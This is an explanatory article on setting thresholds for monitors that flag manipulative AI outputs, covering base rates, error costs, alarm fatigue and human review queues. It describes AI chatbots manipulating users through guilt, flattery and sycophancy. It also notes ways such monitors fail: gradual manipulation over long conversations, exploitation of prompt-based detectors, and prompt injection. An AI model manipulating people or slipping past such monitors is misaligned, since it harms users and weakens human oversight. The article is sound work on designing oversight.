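# Setting thresholds for monitors of manipulative AI outputs when human reviewers suffer alarm fatigue

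## What a manipulation monitor does and how it can err

A manipulation monitor automatically scores an AI system's outputs for signs that they influence people by bypassing their reasoning. When a score reaches a set threshold, the monitor flags the output. Flagged outputs often go to a human reviewer, who decides what to do about them.

Choosing the threshold is difficult because manipulative outputs are rare. A low threshold catches most of them but also flags many more harmless outputs, and reviewers who see one false alarm after another start paying less attention to every flag. This is called alarm fatigue, and it is best documented in hospitals and aviation, where most of the alarms that nurses and pilots get need no response. A high threshold gives reviewers fewer false alarms but lets more manipulation through.

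### What counts as manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence on a person's decisions that deliberately circumvents or weakens that person's capacity to reason. It may exploit cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or it may misrepresent information. The paper builds on earlier work that also came from Google DeepMind, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which defines manipulation at the level of individual outputs. Under that definition, an output is manipulative if it is likely to shape or reinforce what users believe, prefer or do, works through biases or misrepresentation, and is likely to degrade the quality of their decision-making. The 2024 definition suits a monitor better because it doesn't require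 establishing what the AI system intended, and a monitor has little besides the text to go on.

Like manipulation, rational persuasion aims to change minds, but it relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and it leaves the person free to weigh them. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to buy a sleep supplement. Either method might lead to a purchase. The chatbot would be using rational persuasion if it summarised the trial results, listed the side effects and then recommended the supplement. It would be manipulating the user if it relied on guilt, for example by suggesting that a caring parent would not spend another day exhausted around the children.

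Akbulut and colleagues treat deception (deliberately causing a false belief) as a special case of manipulation. A reply that cites an invented clinical trial would be deceptive. The guilt-laden reply contains no false statement, so a monitor that only checked facts would pass it.

Sycophancy is harder to classify. El-Sayed and colleagues use the word for a model's habit of adjusting its answers to the user's view, whether or not that view is correct. For example, a chatbot is sycophantic if it agrees that the supplement cures insomnia only because the user thinks so. They list sycophancy with politeness and flattery among the features that build trust and rapport. Trust makes people more receptive to good arguments as well as to manipulation, and a sycophantic answer may be true.

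El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise while also shaming the client about their body. Such mixed cases are one reason to give outputs a graded score instead of a yes or no.

### From text to flag

The monitor receives the text of the reply about the caring parent, perhaps with the conversation that led up to it, and passes it to a detector. The detector can be a second language model prompted with a definition of manipulation and a few examples. Developers can also train a model for the purpose, which according to El-Sayed and colleagues takes between 100 and 10,000 labelled examples.

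Akbulut and colleagues built a detector of the first sort. Their language model checks each response for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, which means painting a group of people as alien or bad
- inducing doubt in one's environment
- inducing doubt in one's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The researchers collected 5,401 human annotations on 499 responses from 271 conversations to find out how far they could trust the detector. They used it to count cues in finished experiments rather than to monitor a live product, but the first half of the process is the same in both cases.

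The monitor flags a reply when the detector's score is above a threshold chosen by whoever runs the service. Suppose the guilt-laden reply scores 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor flags it if the threshold is 0.60, but not if the threshold is 0.80.

The operator also decides what happens after a flag. The system can block the reply before it reaches the user, attach a warning to it, or put it in a reviewer's queue. A mistaken block deprives the user of a good answer, and the company may never notice. A mistaken warning casts doubt on sound advice. A mistaken flag in the queue takes up only a few minutes of a reviewer's time, but those minutes add up over many flags. Queues are also slow, so in a live chat the user will often have read the reply before anyone opens the flag.

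Operators have practical and legal reasons to combine software with human review. A popular chatbot produces more text than any staff could read, so software has to sort it first. But whether persuasion does harm depends on circumstances that a score may not reflect. El-Sayed and colleagues mention advice to track calories, which may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight; a reviewer can look into the user's circumstances. In the European Union, Article 5 of the AI Act bans harmful manipulation, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists among the prohibited practices. This ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 14, as amended and shown on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744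 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the start of this duty to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Neither article mentions manipulation monitors, and an ordinary chatbot falls under Article 14 only if its use counts as high-risk.

### Four possible outcomes

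An output is either manipulative or harmless, and the monitor either flags it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. The table gives illustrative figures for a service that produces 100 manipulative and 100,000 harmless outputs a day.

| | Monitor raises a flag | Monitor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 manipulative outputs | 90 true flags | 10 misses |
| 100,000 harmless outputs | 1,000 false flags | 99,000 correct silences |

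Several standard measures come straight from these cells:

- **Prevalence**, or the base rate, is the share of all outputs that are manipulative: here about 0.1%.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of manipulative outputs that get a flag, here 90%. The remaining 10% is the miss rate.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of harmless outputs that get a flag, here 1%.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that are true. Here it is 90 out of 1,090, or about 8%. Medical writers use the term positive predictive value for the same thing.

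Eleven of every twelve flags in this example are false, even though the monitor's false positive rate is only 1%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that the monitor flags, whereas precision is the share of flags that are correct. Flagging 1% of the 100,000 harmless outputs produces 1,000 false flags, while catching 90% of the 100 manipulative outputs produces only 90 true ones. If the same monitor ran on a service with 1,000 manipulative outputs a day, it would raise 900 true flags beside the 1,000 false ones, and precision would rise from 8% to 47% without any improvement in the detector.

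Overall accuracy is an even poorer guide. The monitor in the table classifies about 99% of outputs correctly, but a monitor that never raised a flag would score higher, at about 99.9%.

False flags tend to come from harmless text that resembles manipulation. Advice to call an ambulance at once for chest pain is justifiably frightening and urgent. A lesson on how fraudsters invent deadlines has to contain the phrases they use. El-Sayed and colleagues explicitly exclude such general information about manipulation from the scope of their work, but a detector that responds to wording may still flag it.

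Monitors can also miss manipulation for other reasons. Over a long conversation, as the same paper notes, a system can persuade in steps so small that the user may not notice them, and a monitor that scores each reply separately may find nothing wrong with any of them. The paper also warns that people seeking manipulative text can exploit weaknesses in detectors that rely on a prompt and a few examples.

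A monitor of this type detects attempts at manipulation, so even a true flag does not establish that anybody changed their mind. Akbulut and colleagues compared the cues in their public policy conversations with what participants believed afterwards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief, while maligning a group and casting doubt on the person's environment were associated with more. These are correlations from a paid online study, and King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, that behaviour in this controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Still, they are a reason not to read a high score as a measure of harm.

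### Correct flags that need no action

A nuisance alarm is technically correct but calls for no action. Mild flattery can trigger one in a manipulation monitor. Suppose a chatbot opens its answer to a routine tax question by praising the user's unusually sharp mind. The praise is insincere and may well help win the user over. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment in which flattery from a computer could leave people with a better opinion of the interaction. A monitor that checks for flattery is therefore right to flag the answer, but the reviewer finds the tax advice sound and has nothing to do.

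The reviewer would not usually have a legal reason to act either, because a compliment in a tax answer falls far short of the Article 5 ban. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the ban applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, these have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and significant harm follows or is reasonably likely. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the Commission's guidelines in principle exclude applications from the ban if they are not reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

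The table counts nuisance alarms as true flags, so precision overstates how useful the queue is. If 60 of the 90 true flags in the example were mild flattery, reviewers would have reason to act on only 30 of the 1,090 flags, or less than 3%.

Better detection does not help here and may make matters worse, since a more sensitive detector finds more flattery. The operator has to decide which forms of manipulation deserve a reviewer's time. El-Sayed and colleagues' ranking of mechanisms by risk of harm is a starting point. Deception and outright manipulative strategies, such as gaslighting and threats, rank highest, while trust and rapport, the group that includes flattery, ranks in the middle. They describe the order as inexact and invite others to contest it. Akbulut and colleagues went further and left flattery and sycophancy off their list of eight cues, which outside experts helped them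 choose as the most important for tracking threats to a person's ability to deliberate.

A monitor that doesn't flag flattery can miss how manipulation builds up. For example, a companion chatbot might praise a lonely user for weeks and then plead with the user not to log off. The monitor might flag the plea, but its record would omit the praise that made the plea more persuasive.

### Alarm fatigue

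Alarm fatigue is the decline in people's response to alarms after many that needed no action. False flags and nuisance alarms both contribute to it. Fatigued reviewers respond more slowly, so a flag they would once have opened within minutes waits until the afternoon. They also check less carefully, closing a case after reading the first line and seeing nothing alarming. And they switch the alarm off, for instance by muting a whole category of flags or setting up a rule that closes them automatically.

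A review system's records show when reviewers respond slowly or mute categories of flags. Cursory checking is harder to spot, because hastily dismissing a true flag leaves the same record as correctly dismissing a false one. An operator can tell these apart only by having someone re-examine a sample of closed cases.

From outside, a shortage of review time can look much like fatigue. Review capacity is the number of flags that reviewers can examine properly in a given period. At five minutes each, the 1,090 flags in the example would take about 91 hours to review for every day of traffic. Four reviewers working eight-hour days have 32 hours between them, so they would skim or fall behind however alert they were.

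Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance means staying at ease when it is silent. Alarm fatigue is a loss of compliance. Reviewers can also rely too much on a monitor, taking its silence as proof that nothing is wrong and no longer looking for what it missed. Article 14 of the AI Act addresses a similar problem by requiring that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It does not mention alarm fatigue.

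## How rarity and the cost of errors determine a threshold

Suppose for now that reviewers never tire and have time to review every flag. The best threshold then depends on how well the detector separates manipulative outputs from harmless ones, how rare manipulation is, and how bad each kind of error is.

Suppose a service produces a million outputs, of which 1,000 are manipulative, an assumed prevalence of 0.1%. The scores of the harmless outputs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and those of the manipulative outputs follow one of the same width centred three standard deviations higher. We measure scores in standard deviations above the harmless mean, so the harmless curve is centred on 0 and the manipulative curve on 3.

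This is a strong detector. It gives a randomly chosen manipulative output a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one about 98% of the time, a probability called the AUC. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measured AUCs of 0.95 and 0.99 on two kinds of attack for monitors that judge what an AI agent does.

The two curves still overlap, so every threshold produces errors:

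| Threshold | True flags | Misses | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 933 | 67 | 66,740 | 1.4% |
| 2.5 | 691 | 309 | 6,203 | 10% |
| 3.5 | 309 | 691 | 232 | 57% |

Lowering the threshold catches more manipulative outputs, but each further step adds more false flags per extra catch. Going from 3.5 to 2.5 adds about 16 false flags for every extra manipulative output caught, and going from 2.5 to 1.5 adds about 250.

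### Why precision is so low

The precision column follows from Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of a flag given manipulation into the chance of manipulation given a flag. An output picked at random is both manipulative and flagged with probability prevalence × sensitivity. It is both harmless and flagged with probability (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate. Precision is the manipulative part of the total:

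precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

At the 2.5 threshold, sensitivity is 69.1% and the false positive rate is 0.62%. If 0.1% of outputs are manipulative, the share of all outputs that are manipulative and flagged is 0.001 × 0.691, or 0.00069. The share that are harmless and flagged is 0.999 × 0.0062, or 0.0062. False flags therefore outnumber true ones nine to one, so one flag in ten is true.

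The formula also gives a quick way to rule out a monitor. For most flags to be true, the manipulative part has to be the larger one. Sensitivity can't exceed 100%, so the false positive rate has to be roughly as low as the prevalence or lower. The monitor in the previous section had a false positive rate of 1% at a prevalence of 0.1%, so most of its flags would have been false even with perfect sensitivity.

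Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that monitors computer systems for break-ins. He imagines a small installation that logs a million records a day and has about two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so only 2 records in 100,000 are part of an intrusion. Even if the software caught every intrusion, it would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At the same false alarm rate but a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% of alarms would be true. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be true, even if the software caught every intrusion.

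Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. The same is true in the manipulation example. If the monitor at the 2.5 threshold caught all 1,000 manipulative outputs with no change in false flags, precision would rise only from 10% to 14%. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth, with no change in sensitivity, would raise it to 53%. When Axelsson compared published test results with the required rate, several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, although a few came close. Axelsson acknowledged that the intrusion figures were assumptions, but the conclusion holds even if they change substantially.

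Although rarity makes flags less reliable, it makes an unflagged output more likely to be benign. At the 3.5 threshold, the monitor misses 691 of the 1,000 manipulative outputs, yet an unflagged output has only a 0.07% chance of being manipulative. That chance was already just 0.1% before monitoring, so the low figure mostly reflects how rare manipulation is, not how well the monitor detects it.

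### The threshold that costs least

A threshold with low precision can still be right. If a miss is harmful enough, avoiding it may justify dozens of false flags.

Consider a single output whose chance of being manipulative, given its score, is q. Flagging it risks a false flag, with an expected cost of (1 − q) × the cost of a false flag. Leaving it alone risks a miss, with an expected cost of q × the cost of a miss. The operator should therefore flag it when

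q / (1 − q) > cost of a false flag / cost of a miss

The left-hand side is the odds that the output is manipulative. By Bayes' rule, these odds equal the odds before scoring, prevalence / (1 − prevalence), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common that score is among manipulative outputs than among harmless ones. Rearranging gives the rule: flag when

likelihood ratio > (1 − prevalence) / prevalence × cost of a false flag / cost of a miss

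Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit this result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 for detecting electronic signals. Their version also counts the benefits of correct decisions. In the shorter form above, the cost of a false flag must include everything the operator loses by flagging a harmless output instead of leaving it alone, and the cost of a miss must include everything the operator loses by leaving a manipulative output alone instead of flagging it.

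In the example, the two bell curves cross at 1.5, where a score is equally common in both groups and the likelihood ratio is 1. The ratio is about 20 at 2.5 and about 400 at 3.5. The odds against manipulation are 999 to 1. Each threshold is the best possible when one miss is as bad as a certain number of false flags, which is 999 divided by the likelihood ratio. That number is about 1,000 for the 1.5 threshold, 50 for 2.5, and 2.5 for 3.5.

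The total costs confirm this. The next table counts each false flag as one unit and rounds to the nearest hundred.

| | A miss costs 1,000 | A miss costs 50 | A miss costs 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 1.5 | 133,500 | 70,100 | 66,900 |
| Threshold 2.5 | 314,700 | 21,600 | 7,000 |
| Threshold 3.5 | 691,700 | 34,800 | 2,000 |
| No monitor | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 2,500 |

These ratios are easier to judge when converted into review time. If a false flag wastes five minutes, a ratio of 2.5 means that missing a manipulative output is as bad as wasting about twelve minutes. The equivalent is about four hours at a ratio of 50 and 83 hours, or about two full working weeks, at a ratio of 1,000. Two weeks is far too much for a pushy sales line, but not obviously too much for a reply that pressures a vulnerable person into handing over their savings. A designer who has the second case in mind will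 rationally choose the 1.5 threshold and accept its 66,740 false flags, provided that reviewers examine all of them.

People can easily arrive at such a threshold without weighing anything. According to Swets and colleagues, buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high detection rate and did not mention false positives. That amounts to giving false alarms zero weight, which under the rule means flagging everything. Swets and colleagues also describe a detector of plastic explosives that the US Federal Aviation Administration considered for luggage. It would have caught 95% of explosives and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless bags. Because explosives in luggage are so rare, it would have raised an estimated five million false alarms for each true one.

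The cost rule applies to the weakest flag still worth raising, whereas precision is an average over all flags. At the 2.5 threshold, 10% of flags are true, but an output that only just reaches the threshold has a 2% chance of being manipulative. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false flag (a cost ratio of 50), the expected harm from ignoring such an output is about equal to the expected harm from flagging it. In medicine, Swets and colleagues similarly give a 5% chance of breast cancer as a possible threshold for further examination, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 19.

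### When a monitor is worse than none

At a cost ratio of 50, the 1.5 threshold costs 70,100 units, while switching the monitor off costs 50,000, because the false flags do more harm than the monitor prevents by catching manipulation.

In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) applied a similar standard to psychological tests. They called a test efficient only if it led to more correct decisions than a clinician could make from the base rates alone. For a rare condition, the test must be right more often than a clinician who never diagnoses it. They complained that publications on psychological tests "virtually never" reported base rates, so readers could not tell whether most tests met this standard.

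Counting correct decisions treats a missed manipulation and a false alarm as equally bad, which is a hard standard for a monitor to meet when manipulation is rare. In the example, a monitor that never raises a flag makes 1,000 errors. The 3.5 threshold does slightly better, with about 920 errors, and the 2.5 threshold makes about 6,500. Most people would think a missed manipulation is worse than five wasted minutes, and if errors are weighted by how bad they are, the 2.5 threshold can be well worth having. Comparing a threshold with having no monitor is still a useful check, and it requires an estimate of prevalence.

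### Adjusting to the setting

The right threshold depends partly on prevalence, so one that suits one service may be badly wrong for another. Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, argued that people in many practical fields did not appreciate even the idea of adjusting a threshold to the situation. The paper's two main examples were blood tests for HIV and inspections for dangerous flaws in aircraft.

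Swets and colleagues later used HIV tests to discuss both rarity and the cost of errors. Manufacturers had set the tests' thresholds when blood banks were using them to screen donations. The thresholds stayed the same when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people, although discarding a pint of good blood does much less harm than alarming a healthy person. Nor did they change between groups with very different infection rates, from an estimated 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If the costs of errors were the same everywhere, the likelihood ratio required for a positive result should have ranged from about 3,000 down to nearly 1. Swets and colleagues also cite a calculation for a company workforce with an infection rate of 0.3%, in which even people who tested positive on both a screening test and a confirmatory test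 had only a 13% chance of being infected.

In the aircraft case, nobody had set a threshold. The US Air Force had 121 technicians inspect the same 149 metal specimens for cracks with ultrasound. Some raised almost no false alarms, while others reported cracks in nearly every uncracked specimen. The technicians also differed in skill, but a spread that wide means each was using their own threshold.

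In the bell-curve example, a tenfold change in prevalence or the cost ratio moves a manipulation monitor's best threshold by about 0.77 standard deviations. With a cost ratio of 50, the best threshold is about 1.7 at a prevalence of 1%, 2.5 at 0.1%, and about 3.3 at 0.01%. An operator who misjudges prevalence by a factor of ten will therefore set the threshold well away from its best value, though not hopelessly far.

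### Youden's index and F1

Some popular methods choose a threshold without using prevalence or the costs of errors. One picks the threshold that maximizes Youden's index, which is sensitivity minus the false positive rate. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and the index increases as long as sensitivity rises faster, which it does until the likelihood ratio falls to 1. In the example, that happens at a threshold of 1.5, where the index is 0.87, compared with 0.69 at 2.5 and 0.31 at 3.5.

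Youden's index does not depend on prevalence, so it would give a threshold of 1.5 whether manipulation made up half of all outputs or one in a million. By the cost rule, a likelihood ratio of 1 is the right cut-off only if the cost ratio equals the odds against manipulation. An operator who uses the index here is therefore treating one miss as being as bad as 999 false flags, probably without knowing it. If manipulation were a hundred times rarer, the same choice would treat a miss as being as bad as about 100,000 false flags.

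In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) used Youden's index to compare detectors of AI-written text. They matched 1,992 human passages with equal numbers of passages from each of four language models. The index suited this comparison because it let them choose each detector's best threshold by the same standard. In a balanced collection, using it assumes only that false positives and false negatives are equally bad.

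The resulting error rates make a larger share of flags false where AI text is rare. On Amazon reviews, the detector GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4% of human reviews and missed 5% of those written by the model Claude Opus 4. At those rates, precision (the share of flagged reviews that the model wrote) would be about 98% if the model wrote half the reviews, but less than 4% if it wrote one in a thousand.

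F1, which developers often quote as a single score for a classifier, has a related problem. It is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, and precision depends on prevalence, so F1 does too. On a benchmark with equal numbers of manipulative and harmless outputs, the example detector would have an F1 of 0.93 at the 1.5 threshold, which is about the best it can achieve. In the million outputs, its F1 at that threshold is 0.03. Pramod and colleagues left F1 out of their benchmark because misuse is far more common in a benchmark than in deployment.

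Calculating F1 at the true prevalence removes the mismatch, but the resulting threshold still depends on an unstated judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false flag. In the example, F1 would then peak at a threshold of about 3.35, which is the best choice only if a miss is about four times as bad as a false flag. An operator who switched from Youden's index to F1 would go from treating a miss as 999 times as bad as a false flag to treating it as about four times as bad, without having changed their view of how bad manipulation is.

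### Caps on false positives

Another approach is to set a maximum acceptable false positive rate and catch as much as possible within it. Pramod and colleagues set this limit at 10% for their monitors. Jabarian and Imas, who call such a limit a policy cap, treat 0.5% to 1% as reasonable for AI-text detectors.

An operator can set a cap using only harmless outputs, which are plentiful, and doesn't need to know the prevalence. Caps also make it possible to compare detectors whose raw scores aren't comparable. In Jabarian and Imas's tests, the best cut-off for the detector Pangram by Youden's index was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, so a raw score of 0.5 has no fixed meaning.

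Caps don't remove the question of costs, though. Swets and colleagues put the general point in a phrase: "any threshold implies some cost-benefit structure". In the example, the caps correspond to these prices:

| Cap on false positive rate | Threshold | True flags | False flags | Implied cost of a miss, in false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 957 | 99,900 | 1,900 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 750 | 9,990 | 84 |
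| 0.5% | 2.58 | 664 | 4,995 | 40 |

With a 1% cap, catching one more case means reviewing about 84 more false flags, which takes seven hours at five minutes each. This figure is useful even if the number of available staff, rather than the harm of manipulation, determines the cap, as Pramod and colleagues argue it does in practice. If the operator thinks one more catch is worth more than seven hours of review, the cap is too tight and adding reviewers would be worthwhile.

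A cap on false positives also differs from a cap on all flags. Pramod and colleagues say that the two coincide in deployment, because misuse is rare and most flagged traffic is harmless. This is nearly true at the lenient thresholds in the example, but at a threshold of 3.5 more than half of the flags are true, even though manipulation is just as rare. A cap on all flags would therefore be much tighter there than a cap of the same size on false positives.

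It is hard to verify that a detector meets a very low cap on false positives. Jabarian and Imas report that Pangram missed only about 1% of AI passages from most models under a cap of 0.01%. With 1,992 human passages, that cap permits no false positives, but a detector with a true rate of 0.15% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing. At a prevalence of 0.1%, precision would be about 91% if the true rate were 0.01%, but only about 40% if it were 0.15%. The 57% precision of the 3.5 threshold also depends on a very low false positive rate, with only 232 of 999,000 harmless outputs scoring that high. An operator would have to test tens of thousands of harmless outputs to confirm that rate.

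### Tied scores

Some caps are impossible to meet because the detector gives too many harmless outputs the top score. The language models in Pramod and colleagues' study rated suspicion from 1 to 10. Suppose such a monitor gives 5% of harmless outputs a 10. A threshold of 10 flags all of them, and any higher threshold flags nothing. The monitor therefore cannot have a false positive rate below 5% and still raise flags. Pramod and colleagues call this limit the saturation floor.

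The floor on the false positive rate can be very high. Some of their tests involved prompt injection, in which someone plants a malicious instruction in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. One monitor, which judged the intent behind the whole conversation, had a floor of 63%, and another had a floor of 86%. The harmless conversations in these tests also contained the planted instruction, but the agent had refused to follow it. A manipulation monitor could fail in the same way by giving top scores to lessons about fraud.

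Jabarian and Imas's results for GPTZero also suggest heavily bunched scores. The detector wrongly flagged 0.71% of human-written passages at every threshold they tried from 0.1 to 0.9.

If the detector in the example gave a 10 to every output above 2.5 standard deviations, the strictest available threshold would produce 6,203 false flags, and an operator who preferred the 3.5 threshold could not use it. Flagging a random half of the tied outputs would halve the workload, but it would also halve the number of manipulative outputs caught, so precision would stay at 10%. To do better than random selection, the detector has to rank the tied outputs. Averaging several ratings of each output, as Pramod and colleagues did with most of their models, can break some ties, but outputs that get a 10 every time remain tied.

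## How the best threshold changes when reviewers tire or run out of time

The previous calculations assumed that reviewers examine every flag and never tire. In practice, a flag does some good only if a reviewer opens it and agrees that the output is manipulative:

cases caught = manipulative outputs × sensitivity × chance that a reviewer examines and upholds a true flag

Lowering the threshold raises the number of true flags (the product of the first two terms). But it also adds false flags, which use up reviewers' time and patience and so may reduce the last term.

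The next table uses the bell-curve example again, with 1,000 manipulative outputs in a million, to show how many cases three kinds of reviewer would catch. Steady reviewers open every flag and confirm 90% of the true ones. Busy reviewers have time for 1,000 flags, which they draw at random and judge correctly. Discouraged reviewers act on a share of flags equal to the monitor's precision, so if 10% of flags are true, they act on 10% of the true ones.

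| Threshold | True flags | Precision | Steady reviewers catch | Busy reviewers catch | Discouraged reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 933 | 1.4% | 840 | 14 | 13 |
| 2.5 | 691 | 10% | 622 | 100 | 69 |
| 3.5 | 309 | 57% | 278 | 309 | 176 |

Steady reviewers catch the most manipulative outputs at the lowest threshold, but for busy and discouraged reviewers the ranking of thresholds reverses, and the highest is best by a wide margin.

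Busy reviewers do badly at a threshold of 1.5 because the monitor raises about 67,700 flags and they open only one in 68. At 3.5 it raises 541, so they open all of them with time to spare. For discouraged reviewers, lowering the threshold from 3.5 to 1.5 triples the number of true flags but cuts the chance that they heed each one to about a fortieth.

Real people don't follow the discouraged reviewers' rule exactly. In the experiments in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), participants who couldn't check the alarms eventually responded to about 16% of them when only 10% were true. At that rate, reviewers would catch about 111 cases at the 2.5 threshold instead of 69, still fewer than the 176 at 3.5.

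For busy reviewers, a threshold of 3.5 is still better than 1.5 when misses are treated as more harmful. When a miss was as bad as 1,000 false flags, the cost rule favoured 1.5, with a total cost of 133,500 units. With busy reviewers, and counting only the false flags they open, the total cost is about 987,000 units at 1.5 and 692,000 at 3.5. Busy reviewers catch more cases at 3.5, and this advantage matters more as the harm from each miss increases.

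### Ranking the queue

Busy reviewers can catch many more manipulative outputs by starting with the highest scores. In the example, the 1,000 highest-scoring outputs include about 405 manipulative ones, compared with 14 in a random 1,000 of the outputs flagged at the 1.5 threshold.

The lowest of those 1,000 scores is about 3.24. Setting the threshold anywhere below that makes no difference, because reviewers run out of time before they reach the additional flags. In a ranked queue, review capacity therefore sets the threshold:

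| Flags reviewed | Time at five minutes each | Lowest score reviewed | Cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 42 hours | 3.54 | 296 |
| 1,000 | 83 hours | 3.24 | 405 |
| 2,000 | 167 hours | 2.97 | 512 |
| 10,000 | 833 hours | 2.35 | 741 |

The cost rule still matters if it gives a higher threshold than capacity does. At a threshold of 3.24, catching one more case adds about five false flags. An operator who thinks a miss is less serious than five false flags should set a higher threshold, even if reviewers then have spare time. If the operator thinks a miss is more serious than that, a lower threshold would be better, but there aren't enough staff to review the extra flags.

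Tied scores would undo much of this gain. If the detector gave the same top score to everything above 2.5, reviewers with time for 1,000 flags would catch about 100 cases instead of 405. Ranking is also harder in live use, where flags arrive throughout the day and the operator doesn't know which scores are still to come. The operator can use past traffic to estimate the threshold that will fill the available time, but on a day with twice the usual traffic, it will produce twice as many flags as reviewers can handle.

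Ranking flags also doesn't keep reviewers from getting discouraged. About 40% of the top 1,000 flags are true, so reviewers who heed that same share of flags would catch about 164 cases. They would catch slightly more, 176, if they saw only the 541 flags scoring above 3.5.

### Designing the alarm and its operator together

Researchers studied the same problem decades ago in cockpits, power plants and automated factories. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treated an alarm and its operator as one system of two detectors in series. An automated monitor checks a noisy signal and sounds an alarm, then the operator looks at the data and confirms or rejects the alarm.

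Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the automated monitor the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold does not give the best results for the monitor and operator together. They concluded that designers could make large gains by considering the operator's workload when setting the threshold. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, report that Sorkin and Woods also found that the monitor and operator together may outperform a person working alone only when the monitor's false alarm rate is relatively low.

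A second detector, such as a human reviewer, can greatly improve precision. Suppose reviewers check the flags raised at the 2.5 threshold and uphold 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. They would confirm 622 manipulative outputs and 310 harmless ones, raising precision from 10% to 67%.

Review improves precision less if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes as the detector. Sorkin and Woods allowed for this by assuming that some of the same noise affects what the operator and the automated monitor observe. A reviewer who judges a reply mainly by its wording may, like the detector, mistake a lesson about fraud for an attempt at it. If reviewers upheld 30% of false flags instead of 5%, precision after review would be only 25%.

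Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues (2000), in *An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds*, tested a similar model on ten drivers in a simulator. The drivers earned money for safe decisions about when to overtake, and a system warned them when the probability that a gap was too small exceeded a threshold. The threshold that was best for the warning system alone missed no dangerous gaps but caused frequent false alarms. A higher threshold, calculated for the driver and the system as a team, caused no false alarms but missed some dangerous gaps.

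Drivers made the best decisions with the stricter threshold. The more sensitive threshold was still better than no warnings. However, four of the ten drivers sometimes ignored its warnings and tried to overtake when it was risky, possibly because of earlier false alarms. Ten drivers are too few to reliably estimate the size of the effect, but the result supports the main prediction that the best threshold for a detector alone may not be the best for the detector and its user together.

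### Starting from the chance that an alarm is true

Operators respond to the alarms they get, so a designer can start by deciding what share of those alarms should be true. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) applies this reasoning to cars. Collisions are so rare that even a good detector gives mostly false warnings, which drivers dislike, so the alarm can be ineffective. Parasuraman and Riley write that false alarms commonly lead people to neglect automated systems in general, often because designers ignored the base rate when they traded false alarms against misses.

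If the score distributions are known, Bayes' rule gives the threshold needed to reach a target precision. In the manipulation example, a target of 20% requires a threshold of about 2.84, which catches 56% of manipulative outputs. Raising the target to 50% raises the threshold to about 3.39 and reduces the share caught to 35%.

A precision target, such as requiring half of all flags to be true, may protect reviewers' attention, but it can cause the monitor to miss most manipulative outputs when manipulation is very rare. If prevalence were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the threshold would have to be about 4.25 to meet that target, and the monitor would catch only 11% of manipulative outputs. A precision target also ignores how harmful those outputs are. The operator still has to compare the cases lost by raising the threshold with the cases gained because reviewers take flags more seriously.

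### Which flags to review first

Reviewing the highest-scoring outputs first makes sense if every unreviewed output reaches the user. In that case, reviewing an output prevents harm only if the output is manipulative, so the benefit rises with the probability of manipulation. The best order changes if the system can also block outputs automatically.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) studies systems with two thresholds. Software accepts cases below the lower threshold, rejects those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a person. If the aim is to maximize correct decisions, reviewers should look at the cases closest to a 50% probability, because the software is wrong on those nearly half the time. At 95%, it is wrong only 5% of the time.

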